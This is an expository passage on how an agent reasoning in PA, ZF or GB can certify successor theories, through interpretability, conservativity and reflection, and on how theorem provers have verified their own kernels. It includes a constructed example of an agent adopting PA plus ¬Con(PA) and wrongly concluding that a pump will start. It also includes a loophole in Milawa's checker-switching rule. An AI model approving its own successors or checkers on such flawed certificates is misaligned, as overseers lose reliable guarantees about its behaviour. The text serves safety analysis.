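For a successor with infinitely many axioms, conservativity can be enough for an interpretation. Suppose S is reflexive and T proves every Π1 theorem of S. For each n, S proves Con_n(S), which is a Π1 sentence, so T proves it too. By the Orey–Hájek theorem, T interprets S. This argument fails for GB because GB is one of its own finite parts, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove the consistency of them all and is not reflexive.

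Joosten mentions a similar pair in arithmetic, IΣ1 and PRA. IΣ1 has finitely many axioms and is conservative over PRA for all Π1 sentences and some more complex ones. But PRA cannot interpret IΣ1. PRA is reflexive, so if it interpreted IΣ1, it would prove Con(IΣ1) and hence its own consistency.

### Using a proof of conservativity instead

An agent that wants to move from ZF to GB can ask for a proof that GB is conservative over ZF. The shortest proof uses models. If ZF does not prove φ, a sentence about sets, then ZF plus ¬φ has a model. If we add to this model, as classes, all the collections that formulas can define in it, the result satisfies GB and ¬φ, so GB does not prove φ either.

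This proof refers to infinite structures, so we cannot formalize it directly in a weak arithmetic. In 1954 Joseph Shoenfield gave a proof that manipulates only finite lists of symbols. His method removes the detours from a proof in GB, so that we can replace each class with a formula that defines it. Each use of GB's replacement axiom then becomes a use of one of ZF's replacement axioms. The procedure is primitive recursive, so PRA can serve as the checking theory W. Because 0 ≠ 0 is equivalent to a statement about sets, PRA also proves Con(ZF) → Con(GB).

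Could S¹₂ do the same? Pudlák's theorem shows that it cannot if GB is consistent. (The following argument combines his theorem with a standard construction in GB.)

1. For formulas of set theory with at most n quantifiers, a class can serve as the truth definition. From a class for n, GB can build one for n + 1. GB lacks the induction to conclude that there is such a class for every n, but it can define a cut of numbers for which there is.
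2. If a number in a suitably shortened cut coded a contradiction in ZF, one of these classes would define truth for every formula in the proof. GB could then prove that the axioms in the proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so that the proof does not end in a contradiction. So Con(ZF) holds in the cut, and we can shorten the cut until the axioms of S¹₂ hold in it too.
3. If S¹₂ proved Con(ZF) → Con(GB), then Con(GB) would also hold in the cut. GB would therefore interpret S¹₂ + Con(GB), which Pudlák's theorem rules out.

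Elementary arithmetic isn't strong enough either. It can iterate exponentiation only a fixed number of times, and the numbers for which the result stays inside a cut form another cut, so the argument still works. To approve GB, the agent therefore has to trust a stronger W than it needs for many interpretations. But the guarantee is more direct than an interpretation usually provides, because if GB proves that the valve never opens, ZF proves the same sentence, with no translation.

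The agent does not have to write out the proof in ZF. This matters because removing the detours can lengthen the proof beyond any bound given by a fixed stack of exponentials.

### The weakest assumption that gives an interpretation

If T does not interpret S, a designer may want to know how much to add to T so that it does. Harvey Friedman proposed looking for the weakest sufficient sentence, and Visser developed the idea. Let S have finitely many axioms. An interpreter of S over T is a sentence C in the language of T such that

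for every sentence B, T + B interprets S if and only if T + B proves C.

Taking B to be C shows that T + C interprets S. If T + D also interprets S for some other sentence D, then D implies C, given T. So T proves that any two such sentences are equivalent.

Friedman showed that every finitely axiomatised theory S has an interpreter over Peano arithmetic, meaning a weakest sentence that lets Peano arithmetic interpret S when added as an axiom. The Orey–Hájek theorem shows that this sentence is Con(S). Peano arithmetic plus Con(S) interprets S by Henkin's construction. Conversely, suppose Peano arithmetic plus B interprets S. Like Peano arithmetic, this theory is reflexive, so it proves the consistency of each of its finitely axiomatised subtheories. One of these subtheories already interprets S, because S has finitely many axioms, so Peano arithmetic plus B proves Con(S).

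This describes Con(S), up to provable equivalence, without mentioning code numbers or proofs. Visser wanted to free Gödel's second theorem from the arbitrary choices in coding. Interpreters also have properties expected of consistency statements. For example, if one finitely axiomatised theory interprets another, T proves that the first theory's interpreter implies the second's.

When the parent theory is as weak as S¹₂, there may be no weakest sentence that, added to it, lets it interpret a given successor. Let the successor S be elementary arithmetic, and suppose there were such a sentence C. For any definable cut, it is enough to add the assumption that no number in the cut codes a contradiction in S, because Henkin's construction works inside the cut. Over S¹₂, each of these assumptions would therefore imply C, so S¹₂ plus ¬C would prove that every definable cut contains the code of a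 contradiction in S. S¹₂ plus ¬C is consistent, because S¹₂ does not interpret S and so does not prove C. But by a theorem that Visser cites, a consistent theory of this kind can prove this about every definable cut only if S is inconsistent. Elementary arithmetic is consistent, so there is no such C.

Visser therefore proposes another weak theory, Peano Corto, over which every finitely axiomatised theory has an interpreter. These interpreters are restricted consistency statements, such as "no proof without detours ends in a contradiction".

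Friedman's argument for Peano arithmetic also works for ZF, because ZF stays reflexive when we add finitely many axioms. The weakest addition that lets ZF interpret GB is therefore Con(GB). ZF proves that Con(GB) is equivalent to Con(ZF), because GB contains ZF and ZF has enough arithmetic to prove that Con(ZF) implies Con(GB). An agent that reasons in ZF plus Con(ZF) can thus approve GB by either method. But by Pudlák's theorem, an agent that reasons in ZF cannot use an interpretation to approve ZF plus Con(ZF), so its designer would have to supply Con(ZF).

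## Which of the successor's conclusions can the parent rely on?

If the parent's theory T interprets S, then S is consistent as long as T is. But the successor will act on particular theorems of S, and the parent may want to know whether those are true. If S proves that the valve never opens, T proves the translation of that sentence, which may be about other objects. T can usually prove the original sentence too if it says that something never happens, but often cannot if it says that something will happen.

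S can prove things about the steps of a program only if some of its objects serve as numbers. In ZF these are the members of the set ω, and in finite set theory they are von Neumann's numbers. Joosten requires each theory to come with formulas that pick out its numbers and make the axioms of S¹₂ true of them.

### Matching two versions of the numbers

After translation, T has two versions of the numbers, its own and the objects that stand in for the numbers of S. In the round trip from Peano arithmetic (PA) through finite set theory and back, the objects 0, 1, 3, 11 and 2059 stand in for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

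PA and ZF have induction for all their formulas, so they can match the two versions of the numbers with a function h. Let h(0) be the object that stands in for S's 0, and let h(x + 1) be the object that comes next after h(x) in S's sense. In the round-trip example, h(3) is 11. By induction, h(x) exists for every x, and h turns sums into S's sums and products into S's products. Induction also shows that every number of S below h(x) is h(y) for some y below x, so h skips no numbers. The numbers of T therefore match an initial segment of the numbers of S, which may continue past that segment.

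We can let x code the whole record of a run, so that a mechanical check on x involves no number larger than x. Since h skips nothing, the check has the same result for x as for h(x). If S proves that the valve never opens, T proves that none of S's numbers passes the check for an open valve. So T proves that no h(x) passes it, and therefore that no x does, which means that the valve never opens.

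The same reasoning fails for "at some step the pump starts". T can prove that some number of S is a step at which the pump starts, but that number may lie beyond the initial segment, where it matches no number of T.

### Parents without full induction

A weaker T may not prove that h(x) exists for every x. Pavel Pudlák showed that T can still match the two versions on a definable cut if T is sequential, meaning that it can code finite lists of its own objects and append any object to a list.

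Joosten's proof of Pudlák's lemma builds the requirements on h into its definition. Call x good if there is a list of x + 1 objects such that

- the list starts with S's 0, and each later entry is S's next number after the one before;
- the entries agree with S's addition and multiplication wherever the results fall within the list;
- every number of S below the last entry is already in the list;
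- any other list with these properties ends in the same number of S.

T proves that 0 is good, and that x + 1 is good if every number up to x is. The numbers x for which everything up to x is good therefore form a definable cut. Solovay's method shortens it to a cut J that is closed under addition and multiplication. T proves that, for every x in J, a mechanical check gives the same result on x as on h(x).

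If S proves that the valve never opens, T can now conclude only that the valve does not open at any step in J, and T may be unable to prove that it never opens. But T can prove of each particular number that it is in J, and because J is closed under addition, T can do so by repeated doubling. A thousand doublings lead from 1 to 2^1000, so T has a fairly short proof that the valve stays closed for the first 2^1000 steps, far more than anyone could simulate.

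Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) is a parent of this kind. It has a cut in which S¹₂ + Con(ZF) holds, so it interprets that theory. Connect the valve to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and opens the valve when it finds one. S¹₂ + Con(ZF) proves that the valve never opens. GB proves this for every step in the cut, but not for all steps if ZF is consistent, because GB is conservative over ZF for sentences about sets and ZF does not prove Con(ZF). (The agents, valves and pumps in this section are illustrations built here on the cited theorems. They do not come from the logic literature.)

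### Reflexive parents

If T is reflexive, it can get from the cut back to all numbers. Joosten's argument runs as follows.

1. T proves that the valve does not open at any step in J. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let F be a finite part of T that includes them, along with the axioms needed to show that J is a cut and to carry out mechanical checks.
2. T proves that for every x, F proves "x is in J". F need not prove the single sentence "every x is in J".
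3. So T proves that for every x, F proves "the valve does not open at step x".
4. If the valve did open at some step x, F would prove that as well, by Σ1-completeness, and would be inconsistent.
5. T is reflexive, so it proves that F is consistent. T therefore proves that the valve never opens.

Step 4 requires T to prove that powers always exist, unless the check is quick enough for S¹₂ to handle. PA and ZF meet all the conditions, so we have the following theorem.

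**Theorem.** Suppose T is reflexive and sequential and proves that powers always exist. If T interprets S, then T proves every Π1 sentence that S proves.

The theorem also implies that a successor that such a parent approves by interpretation cannot prove any Π1 safety claim that the parent could not prove, though it may find proofs of safety claims faster.

### Trusting a proof before anyone has found it

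The theorem is about what T proves, and a parent that reasons in T may need T to prove something about S. We can distinguish three statements:

- *Transfer*: for each Π1 sentence π, if S proves π, then T proves π.
- *Provable transfer*: T proves that, for every Π1 sentence π, if S proves π, then T proves π.
- *Π1 reflection*: for each Π1 sentence π, T proves Prov_S(⌜π⌝) → π.

Transfer is enough if the successor shows the parent its proof, because the parent can then search for a proof of the same sentence in T and is certain to find one. Provable transfer covers proofs that the successor has not found yet. Joosten shows that S¹₂ can carry out the argument for transfer, so T has provable transfer once it can prove that it is reflexive and interprets S. In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser gives a short proof inside PA for theories that add a single sentence to PA.

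With provable transfer, the parent can conclude that it could have proved any safety claim the successor will prove. This doesn't yet show the parent that the claim is true, because it would also need the implication from "T proves π" to π, and by Löb's theorem T proves that implication only for sentences it already proves.

For a safety goal, the tiling agent needs Π1 reflection, which T proves for S exactly when T proves Con(S). The derivation of the Löbian obstacle already showed one direction by obtaining Con(S) from the single case 0 ≠ 0. For the converse, suppose T proves Con(S). Then T can argue, for any Π1 sentence π, that if S proved π and π were false, S would also prove ¬π by Σ1-completeness, which contradicts Con(S).

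A certificate that the parent's theory T interprets the successor's theory S gives Con(T) → Con(S). *Finitely Axiomatized Theories Lack Self-Comprehension* (2021) states this step for S¹₂, and also for translations based on forcing. So T plus Con(T) proves Π1 reflection for S, the principle that every Π1 sentence S proves is true. A designer who assumes that T is consistent can rely in advance on every Π1 safety claim the successor will prove. If S contains T, the parent itself cannot do this, because T does not prove Con(T).

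The argument from Con(S) to the truth of π also explains why transfer doesn't require Con(S). Given a particular proof of π in S, we can choose n so that every axiom it uses has a code up to n. By the Orey–Hájek theorem, a reflexive T that interprets S proves Con_n(S), so T can prove π by the same argument with Con_n(S) in place of Con(S). Π1 reflection has to cover all proofs at once, so we can't choose n to fit a particular proof.

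If T is consistent and contains IΣ1, and S contains T, the parent cannot justify in T even trusting only those of the successor's proofs whose codes lie in some cut I. This restriction would exclude no proofs in practice, since T proves of each particular number that it is in I, however long the proof it codes. But the parent would have to prove in T that no number in I codes a contradiction in S. It would follow that no number in I codes a contradiction in T, and Cheng cites a theorem that such a T cannot prove this for any cut.

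### Peano arithmetic plus its own inconsistency

None of this extends to claims that something will happen. In the standard counterexample, T is PA and S is PA plus ¬Con(PA), the false claim that PA proves a contradiction. PA interprets S, by a theorem of Solomon Feferman.

Joosten proves this by showing first that PA already proves every Π1 theorem of S. Suppose S proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA proves ¬Con(PA) → π. Now argue inside PA:

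1. Assume that PA proves π, and suppose that π is false.
2. Then ¬π is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves ¬π too.
3. PA is therefore inconsistent, which is to say ¬Con(PA).
4. But ¬Con(PA) implies π, so π is true after all.

This shows that PA proves Prov_PA(⌜π⌝) → π. By Löb's theorem, PA proves π.

S is reflexive, because every theory that adds finitely many axioms to PA is. So S proves Con_n(S) for every n. These are Π1 sentences, so PA proves them too, and PA therefore interprets S by the Orey–Hájek theorem. S proves that the axioms of PA are inconsistent, but for each particular n it also proves that the axioms with codes up to n are consistent.

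A second proof shows what the translation looks like by combining two principles from Visser's *Peano's Smart Children*, one for splitting into cases and one for Henkin's construction. If PA is inconsistent, the translation leaves every symbol unchanged, since the ordinary numbers then satisfy S. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove, S is consistent too, and Henkin's construction provides objects that satisfy S. Writing the case distinction into the domain formula and the formula for each symbol gives a single translation that covers both cases. PA cannot prove which case holds, but it proves the translated axioms in both.

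If PA is consistent, the second case applies. The translated sentence "some number codes a contradiction in PA" is about Henkin's objects, and the "number" it refers to is non-standard. Engler (2018), in *Does relative interpretation preserve meaning?*, uses Feferman's theorem to argue that relative interpretation does not always preserve a theory's meaning.

Joosten's argument works for ZF as well as PA, and Visser (2026), in *Self-Interpretations and Krajíček-Theories*, gives a version for theories with finitely many axioms, such as GB. Such a theory interprets itself plus the claim that it proves a contradiction using only formulas up to a certain complexity. Visser (2014), in *Jumping in Arithmetic*, gives a kind of converse: if a theory U interprets U plus a new sentence, then that sentence is "in a sense, an inconsistency statement over U".

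### An agent that waits for the pump

Suppose an agent reasons in PA and looks after a water tank. Its rule for replacing its axioms is to accept any theory S for which it has a certificate that PA interprets S. Someone proposes PA plus ¬Con(PA), perhaps because the extra axiom shortens some proofs. The certificate that PA interprets this theory is sound, so the agent installs the new axioms.

The agent can still rely on what it proves about the valve, because whenever it proves that the valve never opens, PA proves the same sentence.

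When the tank runs low, the agent has to start the pump. It can set a timer that starts the pump at step 5,000, which drains a battery. Or it can connect the pump to the program from the earlier example, which waits for a contradiction in PA and doesn't drain the battery. In its new theory, the agent proves that either method will start the pump at some step, so it chooses the program to save the battery. If PA is consistent, the pump never starts and the tank isn't refilled.

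The theory proves that the pump will start at some step, but it also proves, for each particular step, that the pump is still off. No observation will correct the mistaken conclusion that the pump will start. When the agent sees that the pump is off at step 10,000, it learns only what it could have proved beforehand, and the theorem that the pump will start at some later step is unaffected. Logicians call a theory without this defect ω-consistent. An agent that requires only consistency could accept a theory that has the defect.

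Setting a deadline would help here. "The pump starts by step 5,000" can be checked mechanically, so a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic proves it only if it is true. The agent's new theory refutes it for the search program and proves it for the timer. The deadline has to be an explicit number, because if it is "the number that this other program outputs", the agent may prove that the other program has an output when it has none.

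Requiring a proof that S has a model would not have stopped a stronger parent from making the change either. ZFC proves Con(PA), so by Gödel's second theorem it proves that PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent and has a model. A parent that reasons in ZFC can reject this successor only if it checks whether the numbers in the model are the standard natural numbers.

### Requiring an interpretation that leaves arithmetic unchanged

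The interpretation of ZF plus V = L in ZF does not have this problem, because ZF proves that φ^L and φ are equivalent for every sentence φ about whole numbers. A parent could require this equivalence of every interpretation. If T proves that φ^τ and φ are equivalent for every such φ, then T proves every theorem of S about whole numbers, including those about when pumps start.

A parent T with full induction can rely on all of S's arithmetical conclusions if it proves one more fact about the function h, which matches T's numbers with an initial segment of S's numbers. T must prove that every number of S is h(x) for some x. The two versions of the numbers then have the same structure, and T proves φ^τ ↔ φ for each arithmetical sentence φ by induction on the structure of φ. This test follows from Joosten's construction of h, but Joosten does not impose it as a requirement. For the constructible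 sets, h is the identity on the numbers.

If PA's Σ1 theorems are true, PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), and no interpretation of PA plus ¬Con(PA) in PA can pass the test. PA proves the translation of ¬Con(PA), so if it also proved the translation equivalent to the original, it would prove ¬Con(PA).

The test also rejects any S in the language of arithmetic that proves a theorem T can't, so the arithmetical axioms it accepts add nothing except perhaps speed. An agent that reasons in PA could never use this rule to adopt an arithmetical axiom that PA doesn't already prove, even a true one. The rule suits agents whose new axioms are about something other than whole numbers, such as V = L.

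Visser's 2026 paper gives a reason not to look for a parent whose interpretations are all harmless, even though such a parent would need no extra test. Visser calls an interpretation of a theory in itself "initial" if, roughly, for every version of the numbers definable in the theory, the interpreted copy contains a version that is at most as long. PA's interpretation of PA plus ¬Con(PA) shows what can go wrong when the copy's numbers run on too far. Visser proves that a sequential theory's interpretations in itself are all initial exactly when the theory is a Krajíček-theory. For every definable version of the numbers, a Krajíček-theory proves that some number in that version codes a contradiction in the theory itself, with a fixed limit on the axioms and formulas involved. If the theory is consistent, this is false of the ordinary numbers, so a parent with only initial interpretations would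 make the pump mistake from the start.

### Requiring conservativity for the goal

The parent can also check whether T proves every sentence that S proves in the class containing its goal, without asking how S translates into T. For the pump, that class is Σ1. If the goal is instead "after every alarm, the pump starts at some later step", the class is Π2, which consists of sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where P can be checked mechanically.

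PA plus ¬Con(PA) is not conservative over PA for Σ1 sentences, because ¬Con(PA) is itself a Σ1 sentence that PA does not prove. IΣ1 is conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) even for Π2 sentences, as Joosten notes, although PRA does not interpret IΣ1. An agent that reasons in PRA and has goals about alarms and pumps therefore does better to ask for conservativity than for interpretability.

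Suppose all of T's Σ1 theorems are true. Then S is conservative over T for Σ1 sentences exactly when all of S's Σ1 theorems are true, meaning that S never proves a false claim that something will happen. If T proves every Σ1 theorem of S, those theorems are true because all of T's are. Conversely, if S's Σ1 theorems are true, T proves each of them by Σ1-completeness.

But a successor can meet this condition even if no certificate can show that it does. PA plus Con(PA) is an example, assuming that its Σ1 theorems are true, as most logicians believe. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so PA plus Con(PA) is then conservative over PA for Σ1 sentences. Suppose a checking theory W contained in PA could prove this. Since 0 ≠ 0 is a Σ1 sentence, W would prove that if PA plus Con(PA) proves 0 ≠ 0, then so does PA. Equivalently, W would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA plus Con(PA).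 PA plus Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. An agent that demands a certificate therefore has to reject this successor, even though every Σ1 sentence the successor proves is true.

Trusting Σ1 conclusions in advance also requires a stronger assumption than trusting safety claims. Assuming Con(T) was enough for Π1 reflection. It is not enough for the corresponding principle about Σ1 sentences, even when S is T itself. Let T be PA, and let the Σ1 sentence be ¬Con(PA). The principle then includes

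Prov_PA(⌜¬Con(PA)⌝) → ¬Con(PA).

If PA plus Con(PA) proved this implication, it would also prove that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), and hence that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof. A designer who wants to rely in advance on a successor's proof that the pump will start must assume that the parent's Σ1 theorems are true, not merely that the parent is consistent.

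## How have theorem provers verified their own logics and replacements?

A theorem prover is a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them. Engineers use provers to verify chips and software, so a bug in a prover casts doubt on everything verified with it. Some prover developers have therefore tried to verify one prover with another, or with itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits these attempts in the same way it limits a self-modifying agent. The developers have used both models and translations.

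### HOL Light verified in HOL Light

HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic, or HOL, in which every object has a type. The type bool contains true and false, the type ind contains unspecified individuals, and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. HOL Light assumes as an axiom that ind is infinite. Only the kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create theorems, so a bug elsewhere in the program cannot produce a false one.

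The kernel itself can still contain errors. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison 2006) describes two kinds from earlier HOL provers. Some were in the logic. A formula of HOL can contain a type variable, which stands for any type, and early versions let users define a constant c by a formula with a type variable that does not appear in the type of c. Suppose we define c as "all objects of type α are equal". Then c is true if α is a type with one object, and false if α is bool. Other errors were in the code, mostly in renaming variables. Suppose two different variables are both named x, one of type bool and the other of type α. The function that takes x : bool to x : α is constant, but replacing α by bool without renaming either variable turns it into the identity function.

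Harrison wanted to prove inside HOL Light that its kernel is free of such errors. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent HOL does not prove Con(HOL), so Harrison proved two nearby results:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL plus a new axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs show, within the parent theory T, that S has a model. In the first, T is HOL and S is HOL without infinity. The model gives ind one member and bool two, so there are four functions from bool to bool, and sixteen from the set of those four to bool. Every type is finite, and HOL can fit the whole hierarchy of types into one infinite set.

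In the second, S is HOL itself, and ind must be infinite. The model must then contain the set of whole numbers, its power set, the power set of that, and so on, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. The new axiom is that there is a set larger than the set of whole numbers and larger than the power set of every set smaller than itself. ZF proves this, because V_(ω+ω), the earlier model of ZFC without replacement, is such a set.

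The two proofs differ only at the start, where they obtain the large set, and at the end, where the second also checks the axiom of infinity. Each proof assigns a set to every type, assigns every term a member of its type's set, and shows that the ten rules of inference preserve truth.

The first result is useful even though nobody works in HOL without infinity. Harrison points out that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables, and these bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the proof would have exposed them. It provides much less evidence that the axioms of HOL are safe, but few people doubted that.

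A bug in HOL Light might also have let it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to turn up in exactly this proof, and a different prover, Isabelle/HOL, can check a log of the proof. He verified a mathematical description that closely followed the kernel's code, but not the code itself. The description left out the rules for defining new constants and types. It also ignored that in OCaml, the kernel's language, a program could alter a text string after the kernel had used it.

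### Adding definitions and assuming a universe of sets

Users most often extend a prover's theory by adding definitions. In *HOL with Definitions* (2014), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used the prover HOL4 to extend Harrison's proof to cover definitions.

To define a type in HOL, a user picks out objects of an existing type with a predicate and proves that at least one object satisfies it. A relative interpretation also requires a proof that at least one object satisfies its domain formula, and we can likewise translate statements about the new type into statements about the objects that satisfy the predicate. (This comparison is an inference from the two definitions.) Kumar and colleagues also verified a more flexible rule for defining constants. For example, given a proof that x = 7 implies x > 5, the rule can introduce a constant c with the single axiom c > 5, without revealing that 7 was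 used. A side condition on type variables excludes the faulty definition described above.

Kumar and colleagues proved in ordinary HOL, with no added axiom, that if a certain kind of universe of objects exists, every theorem of HOL is true in it. The universe must have a membership relation that satisfies certain axioms of set theory, including infinity, and a way of choosing a member from each non-empty set. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, a longer version of the work by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, explains why HOL can prove this. A rule of inference is sound if its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold, and one can prove that without proving that any model exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that such a universe exists.

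A conditional theorem is of no use if nothing can meet its condition, so Kumar and colleagues tested their set theory axioms using Ackermann's coding of finite sets as binary numbers. All the axioms except infinity hold there, which confirmed again, with no assumptions, that HOL without infinity is consistent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later derived the existence of a suitable universe from a simpler axiom, that a set of a certain very large size exists.

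In the 2014 work, Kumar and colleagues also wrote the kernel's functions in HOL, following the original code, and proved that these functions produce only theorems of the logic. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved each translation correct. Kumar's dissertation (2016) describes the resulting kernel and a verified environment designed to run it.

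### How Milawa replaces its proof checker

Jared Davis built a prover called Milawa that can change itself while it is running, which none of these proofs allows. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes its kernel, a 1,700-line Lisp program. The first 800 lines are a proof checker for a simple logic of recursive functions on whole numbers, symbols and pairs. The rest is a loop that accepts four commands. A user can submit a theorem with its proof, define a recursive function, define a function that picks an object with a given property, or switch to a new proof checker. The functions that pick an object take the place of "there is", since the logic has no quantifiers.

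Before it accepts a switch, the kernel requires a proof of what Davis called the fidelity claim. Let N(φ, x) mean that the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, and let T be Milawa's logic. Apart from some details about lists of axioms and earlier theorems, the claim is

∀φ ∀x (N(φ, x) → ∃p Proof_T(φ, p)).

The checker currently in use has to accept a proof that, whenever the new checker accepts a sentence, the original checker would accept some proof of the same sentence.

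The formula is the earlier definition of theorems interpretability, with T as the host theory and the identity as the translation. Every sentence translates to itself, so a sentence about the valve keeps its meaning after the switch. (Davis and Myreen do not discuss interpretations; this comparison comes from the definitions.) The new checker cannot add to what Milawa can prove, and a checker that accepted nothing would also pass the test. Löb's theorem does not prevent the switch, because the kernel never requires a proof that the accepted sentences are true.

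Switching checkers is meant to shorten proofs. Suppose we have proved "A or B" and want "B or A". With the original checker, this takes two more steps: writing down the axiom "not A or A" and combining it with "A or B" by a rule called cut. To add "from A or B, infer B or A" as a single step, Davis wrote a function in Milawa's logic that takes any proof of "A or B" and returns the longer proof of "B or A". Davis then proved that the function returns a well-formed proof, that this proof has the right conclusion, and that the original checker accepts it. Functions for more complicated steps call the simpler functions, so most of the proofs about them can rely on what Davis had already proved.

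Milawa's most powerful checker runs whole proof-search strategies as single steps. A proof of its fidelity in primitive steps would have been too large to construct, so Davis used a series of checkers, each of which verified the next. To show how the levels affect proof size, Davis and Myreen wrote one proof of moderate difficulty for each level and counted the pairs of objects needed to store it.

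| Level | Steps added | Size (millions of pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules only | too large to build | – |
| 2 | propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | tracking assumptions while rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | basic splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
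| 7 | full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | records of rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining strategies | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The check took almost nine hours at level 2 and less than three minutes at level 11.

The stages required large proofs. Level 2 adds only 26 rules, but the proof of its fidelity used 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, though about 80 per cent of the definitions and theorems belonged to general libraries. All the stages together needed 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes.

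HOL Light works without replacing its checker. A user who wants a new kind of step writes a program that breaks it down into primitive steps, and the kernel checks them every time. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, argued that this was usually fast enough, and that critics who called it too slow had offered neither theory nor case studies. Milawa's figures may not fill that gap, because Milawa has to store each proof in full. As Davis and Myreen acknowledge, HOL provers can discard steps once they have checked them, and proofs in higher-order logic are likely to be much shorter.

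For an agent, Harrison's alternative corresponds to a successor that shows its parent every proof. The parent then does not need to trust the successor's checker, but it has to keep checking the proofs itself.

### What the fidelity claim leaves open

T can prove the fidelity claim even if the claim is false. "Some p is a proof of φ in T" is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA), the theory that made the agent wait for the pump. This theory proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in T. So it proves the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts 0 ≠ 0. A prover that used this theory with Milawa's rule could install that checker.

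A slightly stricter rule would avoid this. Instead of a proof that p exists, the kernel could ask for a primitive recursive function e that computes it, and a proof in T of

∀φ ∀x (N(φ, x) → Proof_T(φ, e(x))).

This is a Π1 sentence, so a consistent T proves it only if it is true. The function e does the same job as the method M in a certificate of interpretation, and Davis's functions for expanding steps into longer proofs already come close to supplying it. (The counterexample and the stricter rule are derivations from the earlier results on Σ1 and Π1 sentences. They do not come from the papers on Milawa.)

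Milawa's actual logic is safe from the counterexample if its theorems are true. Myreen and Davis's *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (the shorter paper with that title, published in 2014) uses a model to prove in HOL4 that they are. HOL is much stronger than Milawa's logic, so Gödel's theorem does not block the proof, and the proof needs no extra axiom or assumption about sets.

Myreen and Davis then verified the program as well, showing that the kernel's code follows the rules of the logic and that whichever checker is in use accepts only sentences provable in the logic. They had already built and verified Jitawa, a system of about 8,200 machine instructions, to run the code. Combining these results, they proved that Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems, whatever input it receives and however often it switches checkers.

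The theorem assumes that the formal description of the processor is accurate and that a small unverified program, which sets up memory and handles input and output, works as intended. Verification revealed two minor bugs in Milawa, neither of which appeared to make false theorems provable. Jitawa takes five days to run the whole series of switches, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system.

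### Translating definitions and programs

Isabelle/HOL, the prover that can check Harrison's log, allows a constant to have different definitions at different types. Combined with type definitions, this can lead to a contradiction. For such a constant c, a user could define a type whose members are true and the value of c at type bool, and then define c at type bool as "that type has at least two members". If c is true, the type has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true.

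Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu proved that Isabelle/HOL is consistent as long as its definitions never depend on one another in an endless chain, counting dependence through types as well as constants. An earlier proof of theirs used models, while their 2017 version translates Isabelle/HOL into a richer logic. The translation replaces each defined constant with its definition, and each defined type with an expression for "the objects of this type that satisfy this predicate", which the richer logic has and HOL lacks. A contradiction in Isabelle/HOL would give one in the richer logic. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, based a proof in HOL4 on a pen-and-paper proof by Kunčar and Popescu, and started from Kumar and colleagues' formal description of HOL. The model is constructed very differently from the usual one for HOL.

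Other provers use type theory, in which a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type. In 2017 Simon Boulier, Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Nicolas Tabareau described a family of translations that turn the programs of one type theory into programs of another. One translates each function into a pair, made up of a function and a true-or-false label. Applying the pair to an input ignores the label, so two pairs with the same function and different labels give the same output for every input without being equal. Therefore, if the original theory is consistent, it remains consistent when we add an axiom saying that some unequal functions give the same output for every input.

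A relative interpretation works on the same principle, but in type theory the translation must also preserve the results of computation, because checking a proof involves running programs.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, is a prover of this kind. According to Kumar and colleagues, Bruno Barras proved inside Coq that a reduced version of its logic is sound, using a model built from sets. Members of the MetaRocq project, led by Matthieu Sozeau, wrote a checker for most of Rocq's core language in Rocq and proved that it accepts exactly the proofs that the written rules allow. They had to assume normalisation, which for programs means that every well-typed program eventually stops running. Normalisation of Rocq's full logic implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove normalisation if it is consistent. The result therefore rules out mistakes in the checker if the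 rules are good, but users still have to trust the rules.

Lean4Lean is a similar project for the prover Lean. Mario Carneiro presented it in 2024 as a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean and fast enough to check Lean's main library of mathematics. He also presented the first steps of a proof that the checker follows Lean's rules. He planned to use that proof to help justify later changes to the kernel and the logic, which would bring the project closer to the agent's problem of verifying changes to its own axioms.

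### Changes that carry proofs

The only change Milawa accepts is a new proof checker. Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that any program able to modify itself could work in a similar way. A proposer, such as a person or a language model, would suggest a change and supply evidence for it. A small trusted program, which Amin calls the gate, would check the evidence before the change takes effect. Fallenstein and Soares similarly divided their agent into an untrusted suggester and a checker.

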